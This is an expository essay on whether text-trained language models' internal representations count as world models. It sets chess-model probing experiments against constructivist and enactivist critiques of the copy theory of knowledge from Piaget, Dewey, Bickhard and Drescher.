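# Are Language Models' Representations Copies of the World or Models Built for Action? The Constructivist Critique and How to Test It

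## Text-trained models, representations and world models

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. As it learns, its internal states come to vary with things the text is about, such as the location of a city, the mood of a reviewer, or the pieces on a chessboard. Researchers disagree over whether this amounts to knowledge of those things. Their disagreement continues an older one in philosophy and psychology over whether knowledge is a match between mind and world or something a learner builds by acting and seeing what happens.

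Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two language models on 16 million games from the public database of the chess site Lichess. Each game was a string of characters in standard notation (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and so on), and the only task was to predict the next character. The models were given neither the rules nor a board, and during training they never made a move of their own and received a reply. Yet the larger model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and it won 64% of its games against the lowest level of Stockfish, a strong chess program. Memorised games can't explain this, since all 100 games in a random sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn. These results leave open whether the network represents the board or uses something else that yields legal moves, and whether representing the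 board would be enough to say that it knows where the pieces are.

### Next-token training

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in the chess models, single characters. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). The training procedure then computes a penalty, −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The lower that probability, the larger the penalty. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) to lower the penalty, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples.

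During training, the network's predictions don't change the text that follows. A wrong prediction about a recorded chess game increases the loss but doesn't affect the game.

A network's training objective doesn't fully describe what the network does. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a network trained to predict tokens does nothing else. Such a network could predict chess moves well by keeping track of the board, or by using a large stock of shortcuts tied to common positions. We can't tell from the objective alone which of these training produced, so researchers examine the network's internal workings.

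### Activations, probes and editing

Each layer of a network represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, with 512 entries in Karvonen's models. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover some property of the world from these activations. Karvonen trained one for each of the 64 squares at each layer. Each probe multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights and returns a probability for each of 13 options: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. On 10,000 games that were not used to train the model or the probes, the best set of probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly. The baseline is about 75%, the accuracy of probes on a network with random weights, because many squares are easy to guess and even a random network preserves some information about its input.

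The probe has to be simple, because a powerful classifier could work out the board by itself from a record of the moves, and its success would then be evidence of the classifier's own ability. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) makes this a formal condition by counting a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could recover it directly from the input.

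Even so, a good probe shows only that the information is there. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers edit the activations and watch the behaviour, as Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did in *Emergent World Representations* with the board game Othello. Karvonen's version for chess went like this:

1. Find a piece the model is about to move, say a pawn on c2.
2. Take the direction p in activation space that the probe associates with "my pawn on c2", and subtract a multiple of it from the activations x, so that x′ = x − c·p. The text of the game stays the same.
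3. Sample five new moves and check whether they are legal on a board without that pawn.

Across 5,000 positions, 92% of the edited larger model's moves were legal on the altered board, against about 41% for the unedited model, which typically kept moving the missing piece. This is fairly strong evidence that the model uses its board representation to choose moves. But the edit was imprecise, since deleting one pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's read-out.

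Balogh and Jelasity (2026) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*. They trained 24 chess models with different data and objectives and concluded that in most of them, the board a probe reads from the activations has no causal role in predicting moves. The change in activations that would most improve the board read-out was almost at right angles to the change that would most improve the move prediction. They also chose the opponent's moves to make the probe's board inaccurate. When a model trained on a large dataset then made an illegal move, the probe's board usually still showed that the move was illegal, so the information was in the activations but was not used in the prediction.

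These results may conflict less than they seem to. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, whereas in Karvonen's 16-layer model, probes could already recover the board accurately at layer 12. A network could use its representation of the board partway through and make little use of it at the end. That explanation is a guess, and high probe accuracy alone does not show that a network relies on what the probe finds.

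### Two senses of "world model"

People call the chess network's board a "world model", and the phrase covers two quite different things.

A state model is an internal encoding of how things are. Li and colleagues define it roughly as follows. A network receives an observation o(w) of a world w and produces activations f(o(w)). It contains a model of w if some simple function g maps those activations to the same simplified description φ(w) that one would get by examining the world directly: g(f(o(w))) = φ(w). Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of this definition.

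A transition model encodes what follows from each action in each state:

P(next state | state, action)

In reinforcement learning and control, a world model takes an action as input and predicts its result, because a planner needs to compare the results of moves it hasn't made. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) contrasts these models with passive ones, which predict future observations without taking an action as input.

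A system can have a state model without a transition model. Li and colleagues illustrate their definition with a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns a camera image into the robot's position on a floor plan, then turns that position into a motor command. Suppose the network learned only which command goes with each position. It would have a state model that drives its behaviour, but it would not encode where the robot would end up if it turned left instead of right. It wouldn't need to, because it could work out the robot's new position from the next camera image.

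The chess network is a harder case because it is given only moves, never board positions. It has to work out the board from the moves, so it must encode something about what moves do, though this could still fall well short of the rules. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined how language models follow descriptions in which objects are placed, moved and removed. The models gathered the relevant information in parallel at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than updating a running state after each step. They handled removal with a crude suppression tag, which predicted several of their mistakes. So a model can give the right answer about the current state without computing the intermediate states.

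One way to test whether a network has learned the rules of a game is to give it positions unlike those it was trained on. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained networks to output the complete position after every move of real games, then tested them on games of random legal moves, where the rules are the same but the positions look nothing like human play. Scores on human games levelled off at around 18 million parameters, but scores on random games of the same length still distinguished better designs from worse ones up to the largest size tested, about 43 million. This shows that testing on human games makes a network look more competent than it is. It shows less about language models, because these networks had the correct boards as training targets and language models don't.

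Balogh and Jelasity found something similar in networks that learned from moves alone. They tested a next-token model trained on 16 million Lichess games against an opponent that chose legal moves to provoke an illegal reply. The opponent succeeded from just under 40% of familiar openings and from 86% of positions reached after 30 random moves by each player. Whatever the model learned about the effects of moves is much more reliable in positions close to those in games people play. Zhu makes the general point that a model can predict plausible sequences without accurately predicting the effects of actions.

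### Which stages of training contain an action loop

The chess models are text-only models, meaning they learned solely by predicting existing text. The systems people use in late 2026 have also gone through other stages of training, and much confusion comes from treating the stages as one. The relevant difference between stages is whether they contain an action loop, a cycle in which a system acts, receives the result, and changes because of it.

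The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the stages in unusual detail. The stages for the largest model are as follows.

- **Pretraining.** The network predicts the next token over 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. This stage takes most of the computing power, and it has no action loop.
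- **Mid-training.** The objective stays the same for another 1.9 trillion tokens or so, but the data now include agent trajectories, which are records of a model calling tools and receiving their output. The network learns from a record of acting. It still doesn't act.
- **Post-training.** Here the loop appears. The team trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning. In each, the model acts in an environment such as a search engine, a simulated user or a sandbox (an isolated computer), a verifier scores the outcome, and the training procedure changes the weights to favour what succeeded. The team then merged the specialists and finished with a round of training on demonstrations, which again has no loop.

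The records of agents at work used in mid-training contain both actions and their results, and developers choose which of these the network has to predict. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), at NVIDIA, compared two options in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. The network later scored 27.5% on a software-repair benchmark when it had to predict the tools' responses as well as the agent's actions, and 37.8% when the responses stayed visible but were left out of the penalty. They kept the second method, which trains a network to produce actions without directly training it to predict their results. This is training for a policy rather than for a transition model. However, this was a single comparison, and they suggest that long, noisy tool output used up capacity, so the result doesn't show that transition models are useless to agents.

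The distinction between models trained only on text and models trained by acting is also becoming less clear. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a base model (one that has not yet had post-training) whose training data include trajectories from its developers' own reinforcement learning runs. The base model never acted, but some of its training text was produced by a related model that did.

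In use, a frontier system acts through a harness, a program that passes the model's tool calls to the outside world and returns the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model together with its harness. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes its current model of that name as running engineering work for days and coordinating hundreds of subagents. Each tool result enters the model's context and alters what it does next, usually without changing the weights. Whether this should count as a change in the system is a further question.

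Claims in this debate need to specify which stage of training they concern. The claim that language models never act is true of pretraining but false of K2-Horizon's finished models or Claude Fable 5.2. The chess and Othello experiments are evidence about text-only models. Millière and Buckner report an argument from Mollo and Millière that concerns post-training. On this argument, next-token prediction seems a poor way to give internal states the function of representing the world, but later training on human preferences can supply that function because it selects states for their contribution to factually accurate answers. Finding a representation of a board inside a text-only network wouldn't confirm or refute this argument. The success of today's agents is weak evidence about what text alone can provide, since those agents have had both kinds of training.

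### The copy view and the constructivist view

On the copy view, a representation is knowledge because it matches the world. If the chess network's activations match the board, the network knows the position, no matter how the match came about.

The psychologist Jean Piaget held a form of constructivism, the view that a learner builds knowledge through its own actions and their results. On this view, a network that has never made a move and experienced the consequences would lack something that knowledge requires, however closely its activations match the state of the board.

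## The copy theory of knowledge and the arguments against it

"Copy theory" is the critics' name for a view that most people hold without naming it. *Piaget's Theory* (Piaget, 1976) presents it as common sense: the world is separate from the learner, and perceptions, habits and verbal descriptions leave recordings that add up to a "figurative copy" of objects and their connections. Intelligence only files and corrects these recordings. All the content comes from outside, and knowledge improves as the copies become more faithful. Since verbal descriptions count as recordings too, this view allows that a network could learn about chess by absorbing records of games.

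Lewis and Carpendale (2023) point out in *Piaget's theory of childhood development* that empiricists and nativists share the copy theory's view of knowledge as a set of representations that match the world. Empiricists trace these representations to the senses, while nativists think they are innate.

### James and Dewey

The American philosophers William James and John Dewey criticised the copy theory before Piaget did. Both were pragmatists, who explain truth and knowledge by the difference ideas make in practice.

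In his lecture *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth* (1907), James accepted that a true idea agrees with reality and asked what that agreement consists in. If you close your eyes and think of the clock on the wall, your idea copies its dial fairly well. Your idea of the works inside copies very little, unless you are a clockmaker, and it's hard to say what a copy of the spring's elasticity would be. Yet these ideas can be true. James concluded that copying is one important way of agreeing with reality, but that the essential thing is for an idea to guide us to the object or help us deal with it. This criticism is fairly mild, because James still thought that some ideas copy their objects, and that verification has to end somewhere in sensory experiences that somebody's ideas have copied.

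Dewey went further in *The Naturalization of Intelligence*, a chapter of his 1929 book *The Quest for Certainty*. He attacked the "spectator theory of knowledge", the view that knowing means observing a reality without changing it. He argued that the knower is a participant and that the object of knowledge lies in the consequences of directed action. He found support in the physicist Werner Heisenberg's principle that nobody can determine both the position and the velocity of a particle exactly. To see an electron, an observer has to bounce at least one particle of light off it. This displaces the electron, so the act of observing contributes to what the observer knows.

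The physics supports Dewey's argument less than he wanted. He conceded that the disturbance is insignificant for large bodies, and looking at a chessboard doesn't move the pieces. Even when a measurement disturbs something, its result can still be right or wrong about the thing measured. *What is Wrong with Dewey's Theory of Knowing* (Bulle, 2018) argues that Dewey's critique also rests on a questionable postulate, which separates the phenomena we observe from the theoretical constructs we use to understand them. Kulp's *The end of epistemology* also finds Dewey's arguments deficient, and lays the basis for defending a spectator theory of *having* knowledge. People may need to act to get knowledge, but having it may still consist in a match with the world.

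### Piaget's circle

Piaget's main argument against the copy theory, given in the lectures published as *Genetic Epistemology* (1968), is that it is a vicious circle. To make a copy we have to know the original, but according to the theory, we can know the original only by copying it. So we could never check whether our copy was accurate.

There are really two arguments here. The one about *making* copies is weak. A camera copies a face without knowing it. In the same way, an optimisation algorithm can bring a network's activations into line with a chessboard although nothing in the process knows beforehand where the pieces are. The argument about *checking* copies is much harder to dismiss, and it is the one that Lewis and Carpendale emphasise. Spelled out, it goes like this:

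1. To know something is to have an internal copy that matches it.
2. To find out whether a copy matches, the knower has to compare it with the original.
3. The knower can reach the original only through further copies.
4. So every comparison sets one copy against another.
5. So the knower can never tell a good copy from a bad one.

Suppose you remember leaving your keys in a drawer, and you go and look. On the copy view, you are comparing your memory with a new perception, which is a second copy, even though you seem to be comparing it with the drawer itself. If the two copies agree, they may both be right, or both be wrong in the same way.

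A defender of the copy view can reject the last step. Two copies from separate sources, such as sight and touch, are unlikely to be wrong in the same way by accident, so their agreement is evidence that both are right. The constructivist will ask how the knower found out that the sources were separate, since on the copy view learning this would require another copy. That's a fair question, but it shows only that checking can't give certainty, which few people today think knowledge requires.

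Piaget also had evidence from an experiment in which children watched lumps of sugar dissolve in water and answered questions about what had happened to the sugar. Before the age of seven or eight, they thought it had been destroyed. Around that age, they began to think it survived as tiny invisible grains with no weight or volume. By nine or ten they thought the grains had weight, and by eleven or twelve they thought the grains also had volume, so they predicted that the water would stay at the height it had reached when the lumps went in. The children never saw these grains, so they can't have got the idea by copying what they saw.

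This is good evidence against the idea that knowledge is a store of recordings, but much weaker evidence against the idea that finished knowledge matches the world. The sugar does survive in pieces too small to see, which is a large part of why we count the older children's answer as an improvement. Piaget conceded something close to this. He described knowledge as "more or less isomorphic" to changes in reality, meaning similar in structure, and said that experience can help us choose among possible models. If so, a learner can tell better models from worse ones, and defenders of the copy view will ask why they can't use the same method.

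### Checking a copy by its predictions

The obvious way to check a representation against the world is to test its predictions. You can follow a map through a city, for example, and see whether the river appears where it should, even though you can't compare the map with the whole city. James called this indirect verification. Nobody in his lecture room had seen the works behind the clock's dial, but people timed the lecture by it and nothing went wrong, which he considered verification enough. He thought beliefs circulate on credit, like banknotes, as long as somebody somewhere can check them directly.

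Constructivists reply that a knower who checks a prediction is comparing what they anticipated with what they then experienced, not a copy with its original. Mark Bickhard's theory, interactivism, which traces representation to a system's anticipations about its own interactions, relies on this comparison. *The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2009) explains that a system can register that an interaction has not gone as anticipated because it has access to both the anticipation and the outcome. On this reply, anyone who defends the copy view by appealing to prediction is relying on the constructivist's account of error. Successful prediction also doesn't settle which copy is correct, since, as James admitted, rival theories sometimes fit everything we know equally well.

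The copy view holds up reasonably well against these arguments. If a map reliably gets you to different places in a city, the best explanation is that it matches the city's layout. Knowledge could likewise consist in a match between a representation and the world, which we could test by checking the representation's predictions. But defenders of the copy view have to give up the idea that a match is enough for a knower to correct mistakes, because even a perfect map can't help someone who has no access to it.

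It's also unclear how much of this requires action. An astronomer can predict an eclipse, watch the sky and find that the prediction was wrong without having moved anything in the sky. A constructivist can answer that astronomers learned to look and measure by acting, which is true of human beings. But that claim is about how they became able to predict, and it doesn't follow from the argument about checking.

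### Encodings and borrowed content

Few modern theorists think that representations are literal copies, and many would say that Piaget's circle doesn't apply to their views. On their accounts, an internal state represents something because the thing causes it, the two vary together, or they share a structure, so the state needn't resemble a picture of the thing.

Bickhard thinks these accounts inherit the problem. He calls their shared assumption "encodingism", which he and Loren Terveen criticised in a 1995 book. An encoding is a state that stands in for something by corresponding to it. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S, which is useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots but not letters. The code changes the form of the representation, but the content still comes from the letter. The dots mean S only because people already understand the dots, the letter and the rule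 that connects them.

Bickhard extends the argument from Morse code, which is a human convention, to natural correspondences, using the example of a neutrino detector in a mine. The detector's count varies with the fusion reactions in the sun without any convention, but a person can learn about the sun from the count only if they already know about neutrinos, fusion and the relation between them. *Beyond the mirror* (2024), a later paper from the same school, makes this point with tree rings, which encode a tree's age for someone who knows about rings and annual growth. On this argument, the same is true of activity in the optic nerve, since nothing in the activity itself indicates what it corresponds to.

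Encodings exist and are useful, but they can't be the original source of content. If each encoding gets its content from an interpreter, and the interpreter understands it through further encodings, the explanation never ends.

Bickhard adds that there are too many correspondences to choose from. When you look at a table, your brain activity corresponds to the table, but also to the light in front of your eyes, the activity in your retinas, the table as it was yesterday, the making of the table, and so on back to the Big Bang. Because your brain activity corresponds to all of these, something other than correspondence has to determine which one you are representing.

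The same objection applies to the probes in the chess experiments. A chess network's activations vary with the position on the board, but also with the list of moves that led to it and presumably with the strength of the players. The probe reads out a board because Karvonen, who already knew where the pieces were, trained it on the correct answers. On Bickhard's argument, the probe's success shows what the activations mean to a researcher. Karvonen's editing experiments partly answer this objection, because deleting a pawn from the activations changed the network's moves, an effect that doesn't depend on anyone reading the activations.

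Defenders of correspondence can generalise from this and say that a correspondence becomes a representation when a system uses it, so no interpreter is necessary. In an example from the philosopher Robert Cummins, a toy car steers through a maze because a peg follows a groove with the same shape as the maze. Bickhard objects that the shape doesn't determine the car's aim. If the aim were to hit a particular wall, the same groove would be a mistake. That seems right, but it is a different objection. It concerns what makes the result an error, and takes for granted that the system can use the groove without interpreting it.

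The regress also bears on where new content comes from. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning, as psychologists then modelled it, only tests and recombines representations the learner already has, so the basic stock must be innate. He suspected the argument had to be wrong somewhere. Bickhard replies that innateness just moves the problem to evolution. There were no representations shortly after the Big Bang, so some process must have since produced them out of things that weren't representations. Fodor gave no reason why a brain couldn't do the same while it learns.

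### Why the system must be able to detect its own errors

Even if a knower can't tell a good copy from a bad one, it doesn't follow that the knower has no knowledge. James attributes this point to an imaginary rationalist critic, who says that our belief about the clock is already true, even if nobody ever verifies it. Many philosophers today would make a similar claim about knowledge, that a person can know something without being able to show that they know it.

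Bickhard tries to close the gap with an argument about learning. Suppose a frog flicks its tongue at a pebble it has mistaken for a fly. A biologist watching can see the mistake, but that doesn't help the frog. The frog can change what it does next only if the failure makes some difference inside the frog. So a theory of representation that leaves no room for system-detectable error can't explain how anything learns from its mistakes. Since animals do learn from their mistakes, Bickhard considers such a theory refuted. The system needs to detect its errors only occasionally, and its detection can be fallible.

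One reply is that something other than the knower can do the checking. Ruth Millikan holds that a representation's evolutionary history determines what it is supposed to represent. Ancestors whose internal states misled them left fewer descendants, so selection has already removed many bad copies. Fred Dretske gives this role to the individual's own history of learning, in which an internal state comes to control a behaviour because it indicated the conditions in which that behaviour succeeds.

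Bickhard argues against Millikan using one of her own thought experiments, in which a lion pops into existence that is molecule for molecule identical to a lion in the zoo. The new lion has no evolutionary history, so on Millikan's theory its states represent nothing, although it would stalk and pounce exactly as the zoo lion does. Millikan can accept this result. A perfect forgery of a banknote is physically identical to a real one, but its history still makes it a forgery. However, having content then makes no difference to what a lion can do now, including whether it can notice a mistake, because even the zoo lion has no access to the results of any checking evolution did on its ancestors.

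Bickhard's objection to Dretske is less convincing. He says that the correlation between an internal state and the conditions for success can't cause the learning, because the animal has no access to that correlation. But a correlation can shape learning even if the animal never detects it. If a bird pecks whenever a certain state is active, and that state usually coincides with food, then pecking will usually get the bird food and the habit will grow stronger. Bickhard could reply that the bird must then be registering whether each peck succeeds, which is system-detectable error. That would be a good reply, but it would make Dretske's theory seem to support Bickhard's position more than it conflicts with it.

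Bickhard's account may also fail his own test. The frog's signal that no meal has arrived is itself an internal state, and it could be wrong too. If fallible detection is good enough for the frog, then a fallible comparison between two copies might be good enough for the copy view. Bickhard can reply that the frog anticipates a change in itself, so it doesn't need to check anything outside itself. But then the frog learns only that something went wrong, which isn't enough to conclude that the thing on the ground wasn't a fly.

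### Whose error is the training loss?

During training, the penalty −log P corrects a language model at every token. Whether this makes its errors system-detectable depends on how we define the system.

There's a good case that the error isn't the network's own. After the network makes its prediction, a separate program computes the penalty and corrects the network by changing its weights. Developers also decide what counts as a mistake, as NVIDIA's researchers did when they left the tools' responses out of the penalty. Once training stops, the network is in the same position as the lion. It has no access to the comparisons that shaped it, and two networks with identical weights behave identically, even if one was trained on trillions of tokens and a random number generator produced the other's weights by chance.

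The opposite answer is that we have drawn the system's boundary too tightly. The network and its training procedure together form a system that makes a prediction, receives the next piece of text, registers the mismatch and changes as a result. This system compares what it anticipated with what came next. Both are inside it, as in Bickhard's own account, so nobody has to step outside the system to compare the text with the world. People designed this comparison, but evolution produced the frog's, and Bickhard can't easily object to a mechanism's origin when his argument about the lions is that origins make no difference to what a system can do now. He could still object that an error must matter to a system that is keeping itself in existence, as living things do, and a training run isn't doing that. But this is a further requirement about stakes, and learning from mistakes doesn't obviously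 depend on it.

On the narrower question of whether a network registers errors and changes because of them, the second answer is better for training and the first is better for a finished network, at least for errors measured by the training loss. A finished network might still register errors of another kind. As it reads a text, it receives each actual token just after predicting it, and it can draw on its earlier activations when it processes that token. It could therefore, in principle, detect that its prediction was wrong and adjust later ones without any change to its weights. Whether trained networks do this is an empirical question that arguments about copies can't settle.

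Even if the error belongs to the system, it is an error about the *text*. Suppose a player in a recorded game overlooks a checkmate and pushes a pawn instead, and for simplicity treat each move as one token. A network that gave the pawn move a probability of 1% gets a penalty of about 4.6 (using natural logarithms), while one that gave it 50% gets about 0.7, even though the first may have represented the board more accurately. Over millions of games, training does tend to correct mistakes about the board, because a network that represents a piece on the wrong square will assign probability to moves that nobody makes. But the loss depends only on the predicted moves, so a mistake about the board that never affected the next token would produce no error signal.

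## What it means for knowledge to be built through action

Constructivists and enactivists have offered several accounts of what knowledge is, if not a copy of the world. These accounts differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests, even on whether knowledge can be true.

### Piaget's schemes

Piaget's basic claim is that a child has to act on an object to know it, by moving it, combining it with other things, or taking it apart and putting it back together. The unit of this knowledge is the scheme, which is whatever stays the same when someone repeats an action in new circumstances. Pushing a ball with a stick and pushing a cup with a spoon are different movements, but they share a scheme.

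Schemes develop through assimilation, which means taking something new into an existing scheme, and accommodation, which is the change that the new thing forces on the scheme. When a baby who can suck at the breast starts to suck its thumb, it assimilates the thumb to its sucking scheme. But a thumb isn't a nipple, so the baby has to move its mouth differently, and that is accommodation. Piaget writes assimilation as a formula:

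T + I → AT + E

Here T is the existing structure (the sucking scheme), I is what it takes in (the thumb), and AT is the same structure after assimilation has strengthened it, with A greater than 1. E is everything about the thumb that the scheme leaves out. Piaget treats leaving things out as a normal part of knowing, because a scheme takes in only what fits it, whereas on the copy view any omission makes a recording less faithful.

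Piaget's best example of something children construct is the idea that objects still exist when nobody perceives them. He describes an 11-month-old boy who had retrieved a ball from under an armchair. A moment later the ball rolled under a sofa. The boy couldn't find it there, so he crossed the room and looked under the armchair again. Piaget concluded that for this child, the ball's location still depended on which action had worked before. Children get past this stage by coordinating their movements. They learn that going from A to B and back leaves them where they started (AB + BA = 0), and that they can get from A to D through either B or C (AB + BD = AC + CD). A child who has learned this can keep track of the ball and their own body in a single space, whatever they are doing.

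One observation can't support all of that. The boy looked under the sofa first, so he may have known where the ball had gone and then fallen back on a search that had worked before.

In *The Construction of Reality in the Child*, Piaget (1955) argues that knowledge starts out practical but doesn't stay that way. Intelligence begins with knowledge of the interaction between self and things, and only later separates the two. If a baby could put its judgments into words, they would amount to "one can do this with this object", and all that would matter is whether it worked. Conceptual thought, which comes with language, aims at truth. So for Piaget, people come to know about an independent world by acting. Someone who holds the copy view could accept most of this as a theory of how children come to have accurate representations.

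### Viability in place of truth

Ernst von Glasersfeld's radical constructivism ruled out that compromise. In *The Concepts of Adaptation and Viability in a Radical Constructivist Theory* (1981), he replaced truth with viability, an idea he took from evolution. An organism doesn't have to reflect its environment to survive. It only has to cope with the constraints its environment imposes, and cardinals, cockroaches, bats and catfish all do so in different ways in Athens, Georgia. We likewise keep a theory for as long as it gets us what we want. Newton's physics is viable for an engineer but not for a physicist who works where its predictions break down. Its success never justified believing that it depicts the real world, because any number of other theories might have worked as well.

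Viability doesn't imply a unique solution, but tighter constraints leave fewer solutions. Dolphins descend from land animals but are shaped roughly like sharks, because water makes most other shapes slow. We could learn something about water from a dolphin's body, and we might likewise learn something about the world from a theory that has survived many varied tests.

Von Glasersfeld answers that many of the constraints come from our own earlier constructions, such as space, time and objects, and that none of them need belong to reality. Earlier constructions limit later ones as a bricklayer's bricks limit what he can build. This could explain why everyone divides the world into objects. It explains surprising experimental results poorly, because the same concepts would usually have fit the opposite result too.

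Viability also requires very little action. A construct is viable as long as experience fits into it, even if that experience comes only from watching and predicting.

### Anticipating interactions

Bickhard keeps the idea of truth but applies it to an agent's indications of what it can do. In *Inter- and En- activism*, Bickhard (2016) starts from the fact that an agent has to select what to do next, so something inside it has to indicate which interactions are currently possible. If you're in the middle of a forest, you can't open the fridge for a beer. An internal state indicating that you can is false there, though it would be true in your kitchen. Bickhard thinks such an indication is the most basic form of representation. The state doesn't need to correspond to the fridge, so the account is supposed to escape his own objections to encodings.

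Bickhard uses thermodynamics to explain why a false indication is a failure and not just one more physical state. An atom stays as it is if left alone, but a candle flame exists only while something keeps it far from equilibrium with its surroundings. The flame helps to do this by vaporising wax and drawing in oxygen. Whatever helps to keep such a process going has a function for that process. A bacterium can also switch between ways of keeping itself going. It keeps swimming while the sugar around it is getting more concentrated, but if the concentration falls, it tumbles before setting off again.

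This is an attractive way to explain functions without a designer, but it doesn't fully explain truth. If there's a bottle of bleach under your sink, an internal state indicating that you can drink from it is true, even though drinking from it could kill you. Whether an anticipation is correct depends on what would happen if you acted, not on whether acting would be good for you.

### Enacting a world

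The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch introduced the enactive approach in their 1991 book *The Embodied Mind*. They described cognition as "a history of structural coupling that brings forth a world" (quoted in Thompson, 2025, *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*). Structural coupling is the process by which an organism and its environment repeatedly affect each other. On this view, neither the mind nor the world exists ready-made before that process.

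By "world" Thompson means the surroundings as they appear to a creature, with some things in the foreground and others in the background, not the universe that physics describes. One of the book's main examples is colour. Species differ so much in their colour vision that it's hard to pick out one set of colours that they are all trying to recover. Animals also shape their world in a more literal sense, by building nests and dams that change the places they live in.

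Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for an organism's part in this, which is to respond to things according to how they affect its own survival. Sugar is food for the bacterium because the bacterium needs it to survive, not because of any property of the molecule alone.

Many enactivists also reject internal representations. Bickhard objects that sense-making depends on what an organism has carried over from its past, which can be wrong about the present. That means it has a truth value, and Bickhard counts anything with a truth value as a representation. This is a good objection to enactivists who deny representation in every sense, but not to those who deny only inner pictures of a ready-made world.

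Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë developed a narrower theory about perception. They hold that perceiving consists in a practical grasp of sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which your sensory stimulation changes as you move. For example, the stimulation stays the same when you run your eyes along a straight line but changes when you run them along a curve. On their theory, this difference is part of what makes a line look straight or curved.

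The psychologist James Gibson also thought that movement reveals stable patterns, but he located them in the light that reaches the eye. On his theory, it shouldn't matter whether an animal moves itself or something else moves it. For O'Regan and Noë, the patterns lie in the relation between movement and stimulation, so people who move themselves might perceive something different from people a machine moves in the same way. Thompson reports that Mark Wexler's experiments on depth and shape support this. Noë long resisted the idea that we bring forth the world, rather than our experience of it, and the sensorimotor theory doesn't obviously need that idea.

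### A program that constructs an object

Bickhard concedes that indications of possible interactions don't look much like representations of physical objects. The computer scientist Gary Drescher worked out how a program might get from one to the other. Drescher (1980), in *Suggestions for Genetic A.I.*, proposed a "schema mechanism" based on Piaget's account of infancy. Each schema has a context, an action and a result, and Holmes and Isbell, in *Schema Learning*, give it a compact form:

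C —a→ R, with reliability P(R at t+1 | C at t, action a at t)

A schema means that if the sensors read C and the agent does a, the sensors will then read R. It describes what the action would lead to, without instructing the agent to take it. A collection of schemas is therefore a transition model whose states are sensor readings.

Ramstad (1992) rebuilt Drescher's program and described it in *A Constructive Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*. A simulated robot with one hand and a movable gaze lives on a seven-by-seven grid. It has ten actions and about 140 on/off sensors, and the program starts with no connections between them. The program compares how often each sensor turns on after a given action with how often it turns on otherwise. The hand is holding something more often after a grasp than after other actions, so the program creates the schema "grasp → holding something".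 The schema's prediction usually fails because there is usually nothing to grasp. The program then checks which sensors were on when the prediction succeeded, and adds "something is touching the fingers" as the schema's context.

None of this gives the program a way to represent an object it can't currently sense. Drescher's 1980 paper works through how it could acquire one:

1. The program has the schema "move hand to the front → touch something". It works when an object is there and fails when there isn't one.
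2. The program searches for a context that would make the schema reliable. No sensor helps, because the object is out of sight.
3. But the schema is consistent over short periods. If it has just worked, it will probably work again, and if it has just failed, it will probably fail again, because objects tend to stay where they are.
4. The program therefore creates a new internal element, which Drescher calls a synthetic item, and makes it the schema's context. At first it stands only for whatever has to be the case for this schema to work.
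5. The program then looks for clues to the item's state. Touching something with the hand in front turns it on, and touching nothing there turns it off.

The item stays on for a while after the hand has moved away, so the program now registers something like "there is an object in front of me" when it can neither see nor feel one. In *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning* (1987), Drescher emphasises that such elements aren't logical combinations of existing ones. This is a small counterexample to Fodor's claim that learning only recombines an innate stock of representations. Fodor could reply that Drescher wrote the capacity to form the idea "whatever makes this work" into the program. That's true, but Drescher didn't supply the representation of the object.

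In Drescher's proposal, the clues become the item's main definition once they have proved reliable. If the robot then reaches out and touches nothing, the program counts this as a failure of the schema and keeps the item. The item started as a prediction about reaching, but it is now closer to a belief about an object and no longer depends on the action that produced it.

Drescher's method of maintaining synthetic items didn't work very well. Holmes and Isbell tested it in flip, a small artificial environment whose sensors don't reveal its full state. The original program mispredicted 42.6% of readings when it used synthetic items and 39.9% when it didn't. It assumed that each item stays on for its average duration, which was often too long. The error fell to 2% when Holmes and Isbell instead used other schemas to predict each item's state and improved the rules for creating schemas.

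Context, action and result became a common design in constructivist AI, which Johnston (2023) reviews in *The Construction of Reality in an AI*. Later programs added features such as rewards for novelty, so that an agent explores what it can't yet predict. Johnston lists rules, finite-state machines, physics simulators and neural networks among the schemas researchers have used, so you can infer fairly little about how a program works from the label "constructivist". Johnston also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who predicted in 1999 that the field would focus on constructivism for decades, by which he meant that machines would construct their own features. Neural networks now do this routinely, and a text-only model does it without acting, so a system can construct representations without using action to do so.

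### Readings of the world and results of experiments

When a robot's front sensor turns on, one program could treat the signal as an observation that there is a wall ahead. Another could treat it as the result of an experiment in which the robot tried to step forward and failed. Hadfi (2018), in *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, builds agents of both kinds. The conventional agent's cycle starts with an observation and ends with an action, while the enactive agent's starts with an experiment and ends with its result.

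In each cycle, the enactive agent selects an interaction it intends to carry out, such as a successful step. The environment returns the interaction that actually occurred, which might be a failed step. The agent, which has no coordinates or map of the maze, stores pairs of consecutive interactions. When the first of a pair recurs, it uses the second to propose what to try next.

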